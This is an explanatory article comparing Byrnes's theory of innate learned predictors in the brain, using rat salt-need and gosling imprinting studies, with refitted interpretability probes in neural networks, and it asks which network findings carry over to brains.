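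Experiments on rats support the idea that innate needs can use learned predictions. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, unpleasantly salty water would soon be squirted into their mouths. When the experimenters later made them short of salt for the first time, the rats eagerly approached and nibbled the lever. They had never tasted the salt while they needed it, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now be rewarding. A circuit that combines a learned prediction of salt with an innate signal of need would explain this, but the behaviour alone does not prove such a circuit exists.

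Asterisk also cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's claim that these regions contain many specialised innate circuits. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types even if his theory of learned predictors were wrong.

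### Learned predictors and refitted probes

Byrnes's predictors and an engineer's refitted probes both find a feature by learning which activity accompanies a signal. They differ mainly in where the signal comes from and how mistakes can be corrected.

| | Refitted probe | Predictor trained by an innate signal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People or another model | A crude innate detector |
| Time of training | After the network has learned the feature | While the brain is learning |
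| Response to changed features | Engineers refit it | It keeps learning, unless its learning period has ended |
| Check on accuracy | Labelled examples held back from training | Later experience, and natural selection over generations |

Both methods can tolerate some random errors in the labels, but they tend to copy consistent ones. A gosling that sees only boots during the critical period learns to follow boots. In the same way, a probe trained on another model's judgements may learn that model's mistakes.

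In the discussion of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a commenter points out that a predictor that stops learning will gradually become less accurate as the brain's representations change. Duan's frozen probes had this problem when developers updated a language model. In Byrnes's account of imprinting, the predictor stops learning within a day of hatching, so the visual features it uses must stay fairly stable afterwards. Researchers could test this by recording how a gosling's neurons respond to its mother during the critical period and again weeks later.

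### Network findings that apply to brains

Results that depend on interchangeable units, such as the one-in-512 chance of finding the tree unit, do not apply to brains. The argument against fixed linear readouts that relies on reversing the sign of every activation does not apply either. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and most neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them.

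The amounts of overlap measured between networks do not carry over to brains. The share of neurons that match across seeds depends on the networks' design and training. Match rates for dictionary features also depend on the sparse autoencoder used to extract them, which has no clear counterpart in a brain.

Networks trained from different seeds can perform well without learning the same individual features. People can probably also learn the same concept without all their neurons responding alike, as Kar and DiCarlo's recordings from macaques suggest.

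Blauch's findings about landmarks and Neyshabur's findings about shared starting points may also apply to brains, which have both. If Neyshabur's findings apply, features present at birth should stay roughly in place during later learning. To test this in animals, researchers would have to identify such features at birth and follow the same neurons as the animals grow up.
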